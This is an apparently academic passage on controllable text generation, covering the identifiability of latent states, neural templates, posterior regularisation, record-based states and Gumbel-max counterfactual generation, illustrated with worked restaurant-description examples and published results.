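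The two designs handle the highlighting differently. In this framework people influence the model only through instructions, so the highlighting becomes part of the input $x$, and whether the summary reflects it depends on how well the model follows instructions. In CSI:Summarization the highlighting changes the prior of the tags, and the model cannot copy a deselected word, however it was trained. The prototype also has a hook network, which estimates what the program would select if Anna expressed no preference. She can read and correct this estimate, which a highlighted prompt does not provide.

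A fair test would have the same people summarise the same articles twice, once with enforced selection and once by prompting a current model. It would measure how often excluded content reappeared in the summary, where the mask's guarantee should give it an advantage, and how often the summary contained errors. Even the first result is hard to predict, because excluded content can bypass the mask through the encoder and the vocabulary. A capable model that follows the instruction may keep a topic out of the summary more reliably than a mask that blocks only copying.

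## How a generator learns choices that keep a stable meaning

The training labels gave the tags in CSI:Summarization a fixed meaning from the start. GenNI's control states had no such labels, so users had to name them afterwards.

Most hidden choices, like GenNI's states, are unlabelled, because collections of text rarely record which fact a phrase describes or what plan the writer followed. A model can still learn a latent variable from such texts by adjusting its parameters to make them as probable as possible, summing over all the choices that might have produced them. However, many ways of assigning roles to the variable's values can make the texts equally probable, and users would recognise only a few of them.

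### Why texts alone do not fix the meaning

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether someone who knew the exact distribution of the observed data could recover the parameters behind it. With a discrete latent variable, they could at best recover everything except the numbering of the classes, which is arbitrary, as it was for the two restaurant topics. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that a model with $r$ classes has at least $r! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times r$ equivalent parameter settings, one for each way of numbering the classes. For twenty classes, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

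This "label swapping" matters little to a statistician, who can look at the recovered classes and name them, but in an interface someone has to repeat the naming after every retraining unless something in the training keeps each class's number the same.

In some models, the distribution of the observed data determines everything except how the latent states are numbered. Allman and colleagues derive this result for hidden Markov models, in which each state in a hidden chain produces one observed symbol. The result is "generic", meaning that exceptions exist but a randomly picked parameter setting has probability zero of being one. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses, Polytomous Attributes* (2025) proves identifiability up to label swapping for a more specialised model, under stated conditions.

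Other models that look just as simple can have infinitely many parameter settings that fit the same data equally well. Allman and colleagues cite one with three classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, but the set of distributions it can produce has only 13 dimensions. Their own method requires observations to be independent of one another once the hidden states are known, so it gives no guarantee for a neural generator in which every word depends on all the words before it.

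Using several latent variables creates a further problem. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each variable corresponds to one factor that people would recognise, such as the colour of an object in a picture. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that data alone cannot identify such a representation. Their theorem concerns two or more independent continuous variables. For any such set $z$, infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ leave the distribution unchanged, yet make every component of $f(z)$ depend on every component of $z$.

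Two independent variables with standard bell-curve distributions make this easy to see. Suppose $z_1$ sets how much a description dwells on price and $z_2$ sets how formal it is. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotated variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A generator that undoes the rotation before writing has two dials that each change both price and formality. It still produces the same texts with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from any amount of text which generator is the right one.

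The theorem does not directly cover discrete variables, but something similar can happen to them. Suppose one fair coin decides the topic (price or location) and another decides the style (formal or casual). A switch then replaces the style coin, and it is on if the text is either about price or formal, but not both. This switch is on half the time and is independent of the topic, so the model's texts stay the same. But a user who changes the topic and leaves the switch alone also changes the style. The example works because the coins are fair. If price had a probability of 0.3 and formal style 0.4, the switch would depend on the topic, and a model that assumes independent variables could rule it out.

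Locatello and colleagues call assumptions of this kind inductive biases. Learning without labels can succeed only if the model's biases happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, they trained more than 12,000 image models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds, which determine the random numbers used in training, on each of seven data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed. They also found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

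Those experiments used pictures and continuous variables. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) studied discrete choices in text in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* Their networks, trained without correct trees, group the words of a sentence into a tree and use it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The better of two designs reached 69.5% accuracy, slightly above the 68.1% of a comparable network trained on a conventional parser's trees.

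Its trees were less impressive. Williams and colleagues trained the design five times, and the trees from different runs had an average agreement score of 49.9 out of 100. Random trees scored 32.6, and the networks trained on parser trees all scored above 67. The trees followed no grammar the researchers knew of. For example, the network joined the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, which produced units such as "Kings frequently".

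The other design reached an agreement of up to 98.5, but only because it learned to build nearly the same left-leaning tree for every sentence. A choice can therefore be stable and carry no information. Instability is not inevitable, however. *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (Zhang, 2020) found reasonably consistent trees across restarts of a later model.

Task performance is therefore poor evidence that a hidden choice means anything to people. Designers have to connect the values of $z$ to meanings that users know, which is called grounding. They can use labels, as in the summariser, name the values after training, or constrain them during training. Alexander Rush, who helped develop the summariser's content selector, also worked on two data-to-text systems that can be used to compare naming values after training with constraining them during training.

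### Neural templates

A template for a restaurant description might start with a slot for the name, the words "is a", and a slot for the type of establishment. *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018) presents a generator that learns such templates from examples in two datasets. E2E pairs each of about 50,000 short restaurant descriptions with a table of facts, and WikiBio pairs several hundred thousand short biographies with tables about the same people.

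The generator is a hidden semi-Markov model, which differs from a hidden Markov model in that each state produces a segment of one or more words. For a text with $S$ segments, the probability of the words together with their states and segment lengths is

$$p(y, z, l \mid x) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(z_s \mid z_{s-1}, x)\; p(l_s \mid z_s)\; p(\text{segment}_s \mid z_s, l_s, x)$$

The first factor, the transition, is the probability of the next state given the previous state and the types of field in the table. The second is the probability of the segment's length, which is the same for all lengths from one to four words. Wiseman and colleagues also tried learning these probabilities, but this gave worse results and could make states specialise in segments of a particular length. With equal probabilities, a state tends to collect phrases with the same function, regardless of length.

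The third factor, the emission, is the probability of the words in the segment. A recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, computes this probability from the state and the table. It can also copy words from the table. In the basic version, the network does not use the earlier segments.

The training texts show neither the segments nor the states, so training has to sum over all possibilities. There are 283,953 ways to cut a twenty-word sentence into segments of up to four words, and every segment could have any of the model's states, of which the best E2E model has 275. The model avoids listing them all by working backwards from the end of the text. Let $\beta_t(j)$ be the probability of all the words after position $t$, given that a segment with state $j$ has just ended there. Then

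$$\beta_t(j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z_{t+1}{=}k \mid z_t{=}j, x)\; \beta_t^*(k)$$

$$\beta_t^*(k) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} p(l \mid k)\; p(y_{t+1:t+l} \mid k, l, x)\; \beta_{t+l}(k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of states and $L$ is the maximum length. The first line considers every possible next state, and the second considers every possible length for its segment. At the end of the text, where no words remain, $\beta_T(j) = 1$. At the beginning, the recursion gives the total probability:

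$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z_1{=}k \mid x)\, \beta_0^*(k)$$

For example, in a model with two states, the text "cheap pub" has six possible explanations. The words can form one segment with either state, or two segments with any of four combinations of states. The recursion first computes the totals for "pub" alone. It then reuses them for every explanation in which "cheap" is a separate segment, and adds the explanations in which both words form one segment. The saving is trivial here, but the calculation would be impossible for longer texts without it. Because the recursion consists only of sums and products, standard neural network training can optimise the parameters through it.

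Wiseman and colleagues gave the model one piece of outside knowledge by assigning probability zero to any segmentation that splits a table value such as "riverside inn". This rule constrains where segments begin and end, but not which state they receive.

To extract templates, the program replaces the sums in the recursion with maxima, which yields the single most probable segmentation of each training text. In one text, the states include 55 for "The Golden Palace", 59 for "is a", 12 for "coffee shop", 3 for "providing", 50 for "Indian" and 1 for "food". The full sequence of 17 states is a template. The program keeps the 100 most common templates. To describe a new restaurant, it searches for the most probable text under each template and picks the best result, unless the user has chosen a template.

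### How pure the learned states are

The states are only numbers at first, but people can name them by looking at what they produce. In the WikiBio model, for example, state 132 produces birth names and state 101 produces birth dates. Wiseman and colleagues measured how well such names fit by computing the purity of each state that takes most of its words from the table. A state's purity is the percentage of its words that come from its most frequent field. Purity averaged 81.7% for E2E and 37.5% for WikiBio.

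The E2E states are good enough to be useful, though uneven, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. On WikiBio, naming an average state after its main field would mislabel more than 60% of its words, so the names would be of little use to a user. Wiseman and colleagues still consider the WikiBio result impressive, because the collection has about 1,700 types of field and the model had only 135 states.

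Purity is also a generous measure of stable meaning, because it leaves out states for connecting phrases such as "is a" and does not fall if several states share one field. For instance, the phrase "is an american" has state 82 in some of the sample biographies and state 127 in others. Purity also does not measure the effect of retraining the model.

The templates also reduce output quality. The usual measure for these tasks is BLEU, which scores an output up to 100 based on how many short runs of words it shares with human descriptions. On the E2E test set, the neural templates scored 55.17, compared with 65.93 for the task's benchmark, a conventional encoder-decoder, and 43.78 for a crude baseline that takes a training sentence and swaps in the new facts. On WikiBio, the templates scored 34.2, compared with 43.65 for a strong encoder-decoder.

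The main cause is probably that the basic model generates each segment independently. A writer who has just used "It is" in one sentence will probably vary the next one, but the model does not take earlier segments into account. Wiseman and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive version, in which every word depends on all the previous words. Its E2E score rose to 59.80, while purity fell slightly, to 81.2%. They attribute the fall to the network relying less on the state because it can infer from the earlier words what kind of phrase should come next, which is a mild form of the bypass problem.

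Taken alone, these results suggest that control has a price, with readable states on one side and good text on the other.

### Posterior control: constraining the states during training

Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, removed the independence assumption altogether. Their generator produces one state and one word at a time, and each depends on everything before it:

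$$p(y, z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}, z_{1:t-1})\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}, z_{1:t})$$

GenNI's model has the same form. The generator is now as flexible as an ordinary encoder-decoder, but the backward recursion no longer works. The recursion saved computation because only the latest state affected the rest of the text. Here every earlier state affects it too, so two histories that end in the same state can no longer share a calculation.

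Li and Rush therefore trained a second network to guess the states of a finished sentence. This inference network, $q(z \mid x, y)$, approximates the posterior. It is a conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of states at once and divides by the total score of all possible sequences:

$$q(z \mid x, y) = \frac{\phi(x, y, z)}{\sum_{z'} \phi(x, y, z')}$$

The score $\phi$ is a product over segments, with factors for each segment's transition, its length and the fit between its state and its words. These factors correspond to the three parts of the neural template model, and a similar recursion computes the total. The simplifying assumption now applies to the inference network instead of the generator. It does less harm there because the inference network processes the complete sentence in both directions and does not generate text.

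Training the two networks together uses a lower bound on the log probability of the text:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y, z \mid x)\big] + H[q]$$

The first term on the right is an average over state sequences drawn from $q$, and it is high when the generator is likely to produce those states along with the words. The second term is the entropy of $q$, which measures how widely $q$ spreads its probability. The two sides are equal only if $q$ matches the true posterior, so raising the bound improves both the generator and the guesses.

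The states have no fixed meaning yet, because renumbering them in both networks leaves the bound unchanged. Li and Rush fix the meaning by subtracting a penalty $\lambda R_q(x, y)$ from the bound, where $R_q$ measures how far the inference network's predictions depart from what is known about the task and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. This is called posterior regularisation because it acts on the states inferred from finished texts.

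What is known about the task, in this case, is that descriptions often repeat the wording of the table. One training example is a table for a café with the fields name (Clowns), type (coffee shop), rating (1 out of 5) and near (Clare Hall). The sentence describes Clowns as "a coffee shop near Clare Hall with a 1 out of 5 rating". String matching links "Clowns" to the name, "coffee shop" to the type, "Clare Hall" to the near field and "1 out of 5" to the rating. Each field has its own state, assigned in advance, and three constraints apply:

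- Inclusion: a phrase that matches a field should have that field's state. The penalty is one minus the probability that $q$ gives to this.
- Exclusion: a phrase that does not match a field should not have that field's state. The penalty is the probability that $q$ gives to such a label.
- Coverage: a field's state should occur once if the table contains the field, and otherwise not at all. The penalty is the difference between the expected number of uses and the required number.

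Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the inference network assigns the type state to "coffee shop" with probability 0.9 and to "with a" with probability 0.2. The inclusion penalty is 0.1, the exclusion penalty is 0.2, and the coverage penalty is 0.1 because the expected number of uses is 1.1 instead of 1. The total for this field is 0.4. A model with renumbered states would have a high penalty in almost every sentence, so the numberings are no longer equivalent during training.

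The labels remain soft, meaning the network can depart from them if doing so improves the rest of the bound enough. The inference network is needed only for training. Afterwards, the generator can select its own states as it produces text, or a user can set them.

Giving each field its own state is reasonable for E2E, which has eight fields, but WikiBio has about 6,000. Li and Rush therefore also tested a variant that learns which fields should share a state. Its constraints require each field to use roughly one state and the model as a whole to use a variety of states. This variant scored 44.2 BLEU on WikiBio, slightly below the 44.7 of the version with assigned states. However, as with neural templates, someone has to name the states once the model is trained.

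### What control costs

With the constraints in place, the drop in score that seemed to come with control largely disappears. On the E2E test set, posterior control scored 67.12, compared with 66.34 for Li and Rush's own encoder-decoder without control states. On WikiBio it scored 44.7, compared with 43.7 for the plain encoder-decoder and 44.9 for a version that reads the table in a more elaborate way.

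A difference of 0.78 points on one test set is small, and Li and Rush do not report how much the score varies across training runs. It is safer to conclude that the states did no harm than that they improved the text.

Their ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time, are more informative. On the E2E validation set:

| Version of the system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| no control states | 70.81 |
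| control states without constraints | 69.10 |
| control states with hard labels | 69.36 |
| control states with soft constraints | 72.93 |

Adding states without constraints worsened performance by 1.71 points, a smaller loss than the earlier one. Adding the constraints more than made up for this loss. In this system, the knowledge that made the states readable also seems to have made them more useful to the generator.

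The version with hard labels treats string matches as observed facts. Li and Rush noticed that it often goes wrong when two fields have the same value. For example, if a restaurant's price range and customer rating are both "high", string matching does not show which one the word "high" describes, but a hard label still has to assign the word to one of them. A soft constraint lets the inference network use the rest of the sentence to choose.

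*Latent Template Induction with Gumbel-CRFs* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) helps separate the effect of the flexible generator from that of the constraints. Its model also has an autoregressive generator and a conditional random field, but it learns its states without supervision. It scored 65.83 on the E2E test set, far above the 55.17 of the original neural templates and not far below posterior control. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require grounding. The flexible generator alone doesn't explain it either, since the same model scored only 60.41 with a different training method.

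Its states are harder to interpret than the score might suggest. Fu and colleagues report that state 8 always corresponds to the rating and state 44 to the restaurant's name, although their sample sentences also use 44 for Clare Hall, the landmark near the café. They found only "a vague correlation" between sequences of states and meaning. State 20 followed by state 12 produced "is located" in some sentences and "is a family friendly" in others, so someone who had seen only the first kind would expect the pair to control the location. An autoregressive generator can evidently write well with states that have no stable meaning, because it can infer what the states leave out from the earlier words.

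Fu and colleagues conclude that all template models lose some performance in exchange for control. Their comparison includes a system without templates that scored 74.72, well above posterior control. Li and Rush likewise list a specialised system at 68.60. These results do not contradict the ablations, because the stronger systems differ in other ways besides lacking states. None of these papers adds grounded states to the strongest generator available, so it is unknown whether control would still be possible at that level without reducing performance.

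### How well the grounded states match the table

Li and Rush also measured control directly by comparing the words in each segment assigned to a field's state with that field's value. Precision is the share of these words that match the table. Recall is the share of the table's words that appear in the right segments, and coverage is the number of fields with a segment divided by the number of fields in the table. On E2E, the version with soft constraints had precision of 1.0, recall of 0.969 and coverage of 1.0. With hard labels, the figures were 0.996, 0.895 and 0.833.

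Precision is measured on the words a model writes under a given state, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the much lower purity of the neural templates, which is measured on the segments a model finds in training texts. Even on WikiBio, which has thousands of field types, precision was 0.83, so most words written under a field's state came from that field.

The perfect scores are limited evidence because the measure counts matching words, and so did the constraints used to train the model. Li and Rush left the field "family friendly" out of the evaluation because its value is yes or no, and descriptions never repeat those words. The measure also ignores the words between the segments, so a sentence could copy the names of the café and the landmark correctly and still get the relation between them wrong.

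Paraphrase is the main weakness of this kind of supervision. Li and Rush point out that string matching cannot connect "less than 10 dollars" in the table with "cheap" in the text. Under their formulas, if "cheap" is the only mention of the price, the inclusion constraint does not apply because there is no match. Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives "cheap" the price state, and suppose that it gives no other phrase that state. The exclusion penalty is then $q$ and the coverage penalty is $1 - q$, so they sum to 1 for any $q$.

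The constraints therefore give no guidance on phrases that string matching misses. The network may still learn the right label for them from other sentences, but the penalty does not encourage this. The summariser's training labels also came from string matching and had the same gap. In both cases, users see a broader meaning ("this is about the price") than training enforces ("this repeats the price field").

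### States that are records

Another way to avoid naming the states is to use the table's records as the states. In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2020) built a generator that first selects a record, such as "PriceRange: more than £30", and then writes a segment while attending only to that record. Renumbering the states can't change what they refer to, because each one refers to an entry the user can see.

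This does not ensure that the model uses the records sensibly. It tended to assign common phrases such as "it is" and "and" to random records, so Shen and colleagues added an empty "null" record for them. Segments could also be too short or too long. In one example, "a French pub" became a single segment for the food record, although "pub" belongs to the record for the type of establishment. To prevent this, they added a penalty that keeps the expected number of segments from differing from the number of records by more than one.

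Because the states have a known meaning, the program can enforce rules against repetition and omission while it writes. It uses every record once and does not stop until it has covered them all. Shen and colleagues report that the model consistently outperforms comparable attention models on E2E and on WebNLG, a collection with more varied subjects. The model may still bypass the record selection, because the encoder reads all the records as one sequence and the vectors for the selected record may contain information about its neighbours.

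Limiting each segment to a single record is sometimes too restrictive. The phrase "a crew member of NASA's Apollo 8" expresses two facts, one about a person's mission and one about who operated it. *AGGGEN* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets each state stand for a group of up to three facts. An automatic tool divides the training text into statements of who did what to whom, and the model learns which facts each statement covers. String matching again narrows the search. If a statement contains most of a fact's words, the model considers only groups that include that fact. Users can set the order of the facts and choose which ones share a statement. Xu and colleagues report better factual accuracy than that of an encoder-decoder without this information.

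Both systems take their set of choices from the input, which works because a table is already a list of named items. No such list includes whether a film review should be hostile or what tone a restaurant description should take. For these choices, someone still has to supply labels or constraints, or inspect the learned states and name them.

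## What-if questions: changing a choice and generating again

Once the values of a latent variable have names, users can ask what-if questions about them. Someone who reads a description of a restaurant's low prices might ask, "What if the topic were location?" This can mean three things:

- Conditioning: What do descriptions with the topic location usually contain?
- Intervention: What does the model write about this restaurant if the user sets the topic to location?
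- Counterfactual: What would this description have been if the topic had been location and all the random draws had stayed the same?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted these questions into three levels, each requiring more knowledge than the last. Conditioning requires only a collection of texts. An intervention requires a generator that can run with the new setting, and a counterfactual also requires the random draws behind the original text, or at least an account of how the program makes them. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, treat writing a new text with a given attribute as an intervention, and rewriting an existing text to change an attribute as a counterfactual.

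### Attributes that go together in the training text

Conditioning and intervention give different answers when an attribute is correlated with something else. Hu and Li built a collection of short Yelp reviews in which 90% of restaurant reviews are positive and 90% of reviews of other businesses are negative. Write $z$ for the sentiment and $k$ for the kind of business. A model that learns to write reviews from a sentiment code alone learns the conditional distribution

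$$p(y \mid z) = \sum_k p(y \mid z, k)\; p(k \mid z).$$

If half of all the reviews are about restaurants, then restaurants account for 90% of the positive ones, and the model's positive reviews will be about restaurants 90% of the time. An intervention removes the link between sentiment and business:

$$p(y \mid do(z)) = \sum_k p(y \mid z, k)\; p(k)$$

The notation $do(z)$ means that someone has set $z$. The weight on restaurants is now 0.5, the share of all reviews that are about restaurants, whichever sentiment the user picks.

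This difference is easy to miss in an interface. A user who switches the code to "positive" intervenes on the program, but if the program has learned only the first formula, the switch also changes the subject of the review. This correlation matters less when the input already fixes the subject, as a restaurant's data table does, but others remain. For example, if most price-focused descriptions in the training text were casual, setting the topic to price would also make the style casual.

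To learn the second formula, Hu and Li's model represents everything about a review other than its sentiment as a latent vector. Labels for the kind of business, available for less than 2% of the reviews, help it learn this vector. The vector may also encode the sentiment, and the generator can then ignore the sentiment setting. This is the bypass problem again. To prevent it, the model rewrites reviews to have the opposite sentiment during training. It scores well if a classifier detects the new sentiment, if the rewritten review has the same latent vector as the original, and if that vector still predicts the kind of business. The last two requirements are the balancing objectives.

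Hu and Li repeated the experiment with online biographies, using gender as the attribute to control. In 95% of the texts, gender was paired with a stereotypical group of occupations. In the table below, control is the percentage of texts in which a classifier finds the requested attribute. Bias is the percentage in which the other factor matches the attribute as it usually does in the training text, so 50 means no correlation.

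| Texts | Model | Control | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | conditional model | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Reviews | causal model without balancing objectives | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| Reviews | full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 |
| Biographies | conditional model | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| Biographies | causal model without balancing objectives | 97.3 | 70.1 |
| Biographies | full causal model | 99.2 | 62.4 |

Without the balancing objectives (second row), the model's text matched the sentiment setting more often than the conditional model's did, but the kind of business also changed more often. Measuring only control would have made this look like an improvement. The full model reduced the bias without eliminating it, and human raters saw a similar pattern in samples of 100 sentences. On the biographies, the full model's text was also less predictable to a separate language model, a rough sign of lower fluency.

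### The same draws with a different setting

Even a perfect intervention only produces a new text. It doesn't show how the original text would have changed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* because researchers often call any text from a modified model a counterfactual. To generate a true counterfactual, the program has to separate the model's calculations from the randomness in sampling.

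The Gumbel-max method does this. At each step the program takes the logarithm of every word's probability and adds a random draw $g_v$, made separately for each word $v$. The highest total wins:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_v \big(\log p_v + g_v\big)$$

The draws come from the Gumbel distribution, under which a draw falls below $g$ with probability $\exp(-\exp(-g))$. With this distribution, the program picks each word with exactly its probability under the model, so the method doesn't change the distribution of the generated text. Once the draws are known, the probabilities determine each word, and the program can reuse the same draws with different probabilities.

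Suppose the next word in the restaurant description is "cheap", "near" or "good". Under the price setting, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and under the location setting they are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The draws for the three words are 0.2, −0.3 and 1.1.

| Word | Draw | Total under price | Total under location |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.2 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −2.30 + 0.2 = −2.10 |
| near | −0.3 | −2.30 − 0.3 = −2.60 | −0.36 − 0.3 = −0.66 |
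| good | 1.1 | −0.92 + 1.1 = 0.18 | −1.61 + 1.1 = −0.51 |

The model outputs "good" under both settings, although "near" is the most likely word under location. The counterfactual answer is that this word would have stayed the same, while the answer for an intervention is that the next word will be "near" with probability 0.7. Both answers are correct, but a user who sees only the first might wrongly conclude that the topic setting has no effect.

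If nobody stored the draws, they have to be inferred from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues sample a total for the observed word, sample a lower total for every other word, and then subtract each word's log probability from its total to get the draws. Many sets of draws could have produced "good" under price, so more than one counterfactual is possible. On average over these sets, the word under location is "good" with probability 0.43 and "near" with probability 0.57. With fresh draws, the probability of "good" would be only 0.2.

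"Cheap" can't occur in the counterfactual, because switching to location halves the probability of "good" but cuts that of "cheap" to a fifth. If "good" was chosen over "cheap" before, "cheap" can't replace it after becoming less likely relative to "good". Under this property, called counterfactual stability, another word can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to that of the original.

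### Why the answer depends on the sampler

Another sampling method can produce different counterfactuals from the same probabilities. A program could lay the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. If the order is "good", "cheap", "near", then "good" covers 0 to 0.4 under price. Under location, that range is divided among "good" (0 to 0.2), "cheap" (0.2 to 0.3) and "near" (0.3 to 0.4). With the same random point, an observed "good" would have stayed "good" with probability 0.5 and become "cheap" or "near" with probability 0.25 each.

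Under any single setting, each word is as likely with one method as with the other, so no experiment with fresh samples can distinguish them. The counterfactual therefore depends on the sampler as well as the model. The Gumbel answer is exact for a program that uses Gumbel draws and stores them, but it depends on a convention for text that came from another sampler or a person. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice because it is simple and has long been used in models of human decisions.

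In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) build the method into the sampler, following Oberst and Sontag's 2019 work on sequences of decisions. Storing a draw for every word in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so they store the random number generator's state and recreate the draws when needed, which adds almost no overhead.

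In Chatzi and colleagues' main example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, writes a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. They then keep the first sentence but change the captain's name to Maeve. If the model continues with new random draws, the story departs from the original after a few words. Reusing the original draws keeps the next sentence identical, and the captain again reaches the island after a lifetime of searching. The stories then diverge, and Maeve's ends happily with the return of her lost love.

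This shows only that the new name, Maeve, led to a happy ending with these draws, not that the name causes happy endings in general. Once the two stories contain different words, the draws also lose much of their connection to the original events. For example, the draw for "sea" at the fortieth word still favours "sea" there, whatever the new sentence is about.

Still, reusing the stored draws keeps the new text closer to the original, on average, than using fresh ones. Chatzi and colleagues found this for both models they tested when they took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one word in each, and regenerated the rest. Pairing texts can also reveal effects that group averages hide. The researchers had Llama write fictional census records for 114 people, in which men and women had the same median income. When they switched each person's sex and reused the stored draws, most of the men's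 incomes stayed the same or fell, while most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that working at the level of words always raises the probability of the observed word, as the method raised "good" from 0.2 to 0.43. This can keep the word but change its meaning, since "good" might have introduced "good value" under price but might introduce "good views" under location.

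Researchers have since used shared draws for other comparisons. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares two models by running them on the same draws, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays a student text's draws after changing the target score in the prompt. The same method would work for a latent variable, since setting $z$ also only changes the word probabilities. If the hook network makes further choices, the program can store and replay the draws for those too.

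### Settings that the input does not support

Some what-if questions have no sensible answer because the input does not support the new setting, such as the price topic for a restaurant with no listed price. For example, Wiseman and colleagues used five neural templates to describe the restaurant Travellers Rest Beefeater. Its table gives a name, a customer rating of 3 out of 5, a riverside location and a nearby restaurant, Raja Indian Cuisine.

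Changing the template altered the order of the facts and which ones appeared, as intended. But one description includes the phrase "providing riverside food", and another includes "serves 3 star food". Both templates have state 50 just before the word "food". In the training text about the Golden Palace, state 50 produced the cuisine, "Indian". The Beefeater's table has no cuisine, so the network copied the area in the first description and the rating in the second.

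The "riverside food" template also has a slot for a price, which the table lacks as well. In the Golden Palace text, three of the template's states produced "in the", "£20-25" and "price range". For the Beefeater, the same states produced "and has a", "3 out of 5" and "customer rating". An unsupported setting can go unnoticed because the resulting text is fluent and true, as it is here. A user who picked this template to get a price would get a rating instead.

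The second example, from the posterior control model, has a different cause. Li and Rush fixed eight different state sequences for the café Clowns, whose table lists its name, type, cuisine, rating, area and the nearby Clare Hall. Most of the resulting sentences are correct, but the sixth describes Clare Hall as a five-star coffee shop near Clowns. The fourth also calls Clare Hall a coffee shop, then says its name is Clowns.

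No field is missing here, so the arrangement must be what the table doesn't support. A likely explanation is that the sequence puts the landmark where descriptions usually put the café's name, and the generator continues with the usual "is a". The state for the name may instead have copied the wrong field. Li and Rush's near-perfect precision scores favour the first explanation only weakly, because they don't come from sequences that a user forced on the model.

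A system could warn users about such settings, though neither paper tests this. The simplest way would be to compare the fields a template needs with those in the table. This would catch the missing cuisine behind both food errors, but it would also flag the missing price, which did no harm here. It would miss the Clare Hall case, because every field is present.

The system could also check how probable the setting was before the user imposed it. The neural template model's transition probabilities depend on the table's field types, so the model can learn that "providing" rarely leads to a cuisine when the table lists none. When the model selects a template automatically, these probabilities count towards the score, so a badly matched template tends not to be chosen. A user who picks the template by hand bypasses that safeguard. The interface could warn the user if the probability of any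 single step falls below a threshold. It should check individual steps because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks with its length, and it should warn rather than block because users often change a setting to get something the model would rarely choose.

To catch the Clare Hall sentence, a checker would probably have to extract the claim that Clare Hall is a coffee shop from the finished text and compare it with the table. Matching words to fields wouldn't help, since "Clare Hall" correctly matches the landmark field.

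### Computing an answer

Both systems produced their examples with constrained beam search, which fixes the states and searches only for words. In the neural template model, the search looks for probable phrases under the first state, moves to the next state when the phrase ends, and continues to the end of the template, keeping the five best partial texts as it goes. In the posterior control model, the user's sequence has a state for every word.

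If states can depend on earlier words, as in Li and Rush's model, this search answers the intervention question when its score multiplies only the word probabilities. If the score also includes the state probabilities, the search answers the conditioning question, because it favours words that would have led the model to those states anyway.

Suppose the first word is "Near" with probability 0.6 or "The" with probability 0.4, and the user has fixed the next state to the type of establishment. The model would have chosen that state with probability 0.1 after "Near" and 0.9 after "The". An intervention leaves "Near" at 0.6, even though it leads to "Near coffee shop". Conditioning lowers it to

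$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14.$$

Conditioning may be better for a user who wants a good sentence with a given structure, but finding out what a setting does requires intervention. In the neural template model, the conditioning and intervention scores rank texts in the same order because the model's states do not depend on the words.

Beam search is deterministic, so if two settings give different texts, the change in setting caused the difference. But it returns only one text per setting, and that text may be barely more probable than many others. A small change in probability can then produce an entirely different text, which makes the setting's effect look larger than it is.

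Random samples have the opposite problem, because they can differ even when the setting stays the same. In the example with three words, two fresh draws under the price setting give different words 58% of the time, so a user who switches to location and sees a new word learns little about the effect of switching. Reusing the random draws removes this problem, but a single pair of outputs can still hide a large effect, as the case of "good" shows.

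### What to report

It is more informative to generate many samples per setting and report the size of the effect. In the example, switching from price to location raises the probability of "near" by 60 percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.7. An estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 24 points with 20 texts per setting and about 11 points with 100.

The report should also state what else changed. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this for several ways of modifying a language model, using 500 sentences for each modified model. Each sentence began with five words from a random Wikipedia sentence, so most had nothing to do with the intended change. Even the most precise method, an edit meant to alter a single fact, changed the text by 10–15% in edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Where the fact was relevant,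 other details changed too. After an edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the museum's founder in one sentence also changed, and its founding date moved two centuries earlier.

Edit distance does not distinguish a harmless synonym from a false rating, so an evaluation of a data-to-text system should also compare the facts in the outputs. After a switch from price to location, the restaurant's name and rating should be the same wherever they appear. Some of these details will vary between samples even when the setting stays the same, so evaluators should compare the changes after a switch with that variation.

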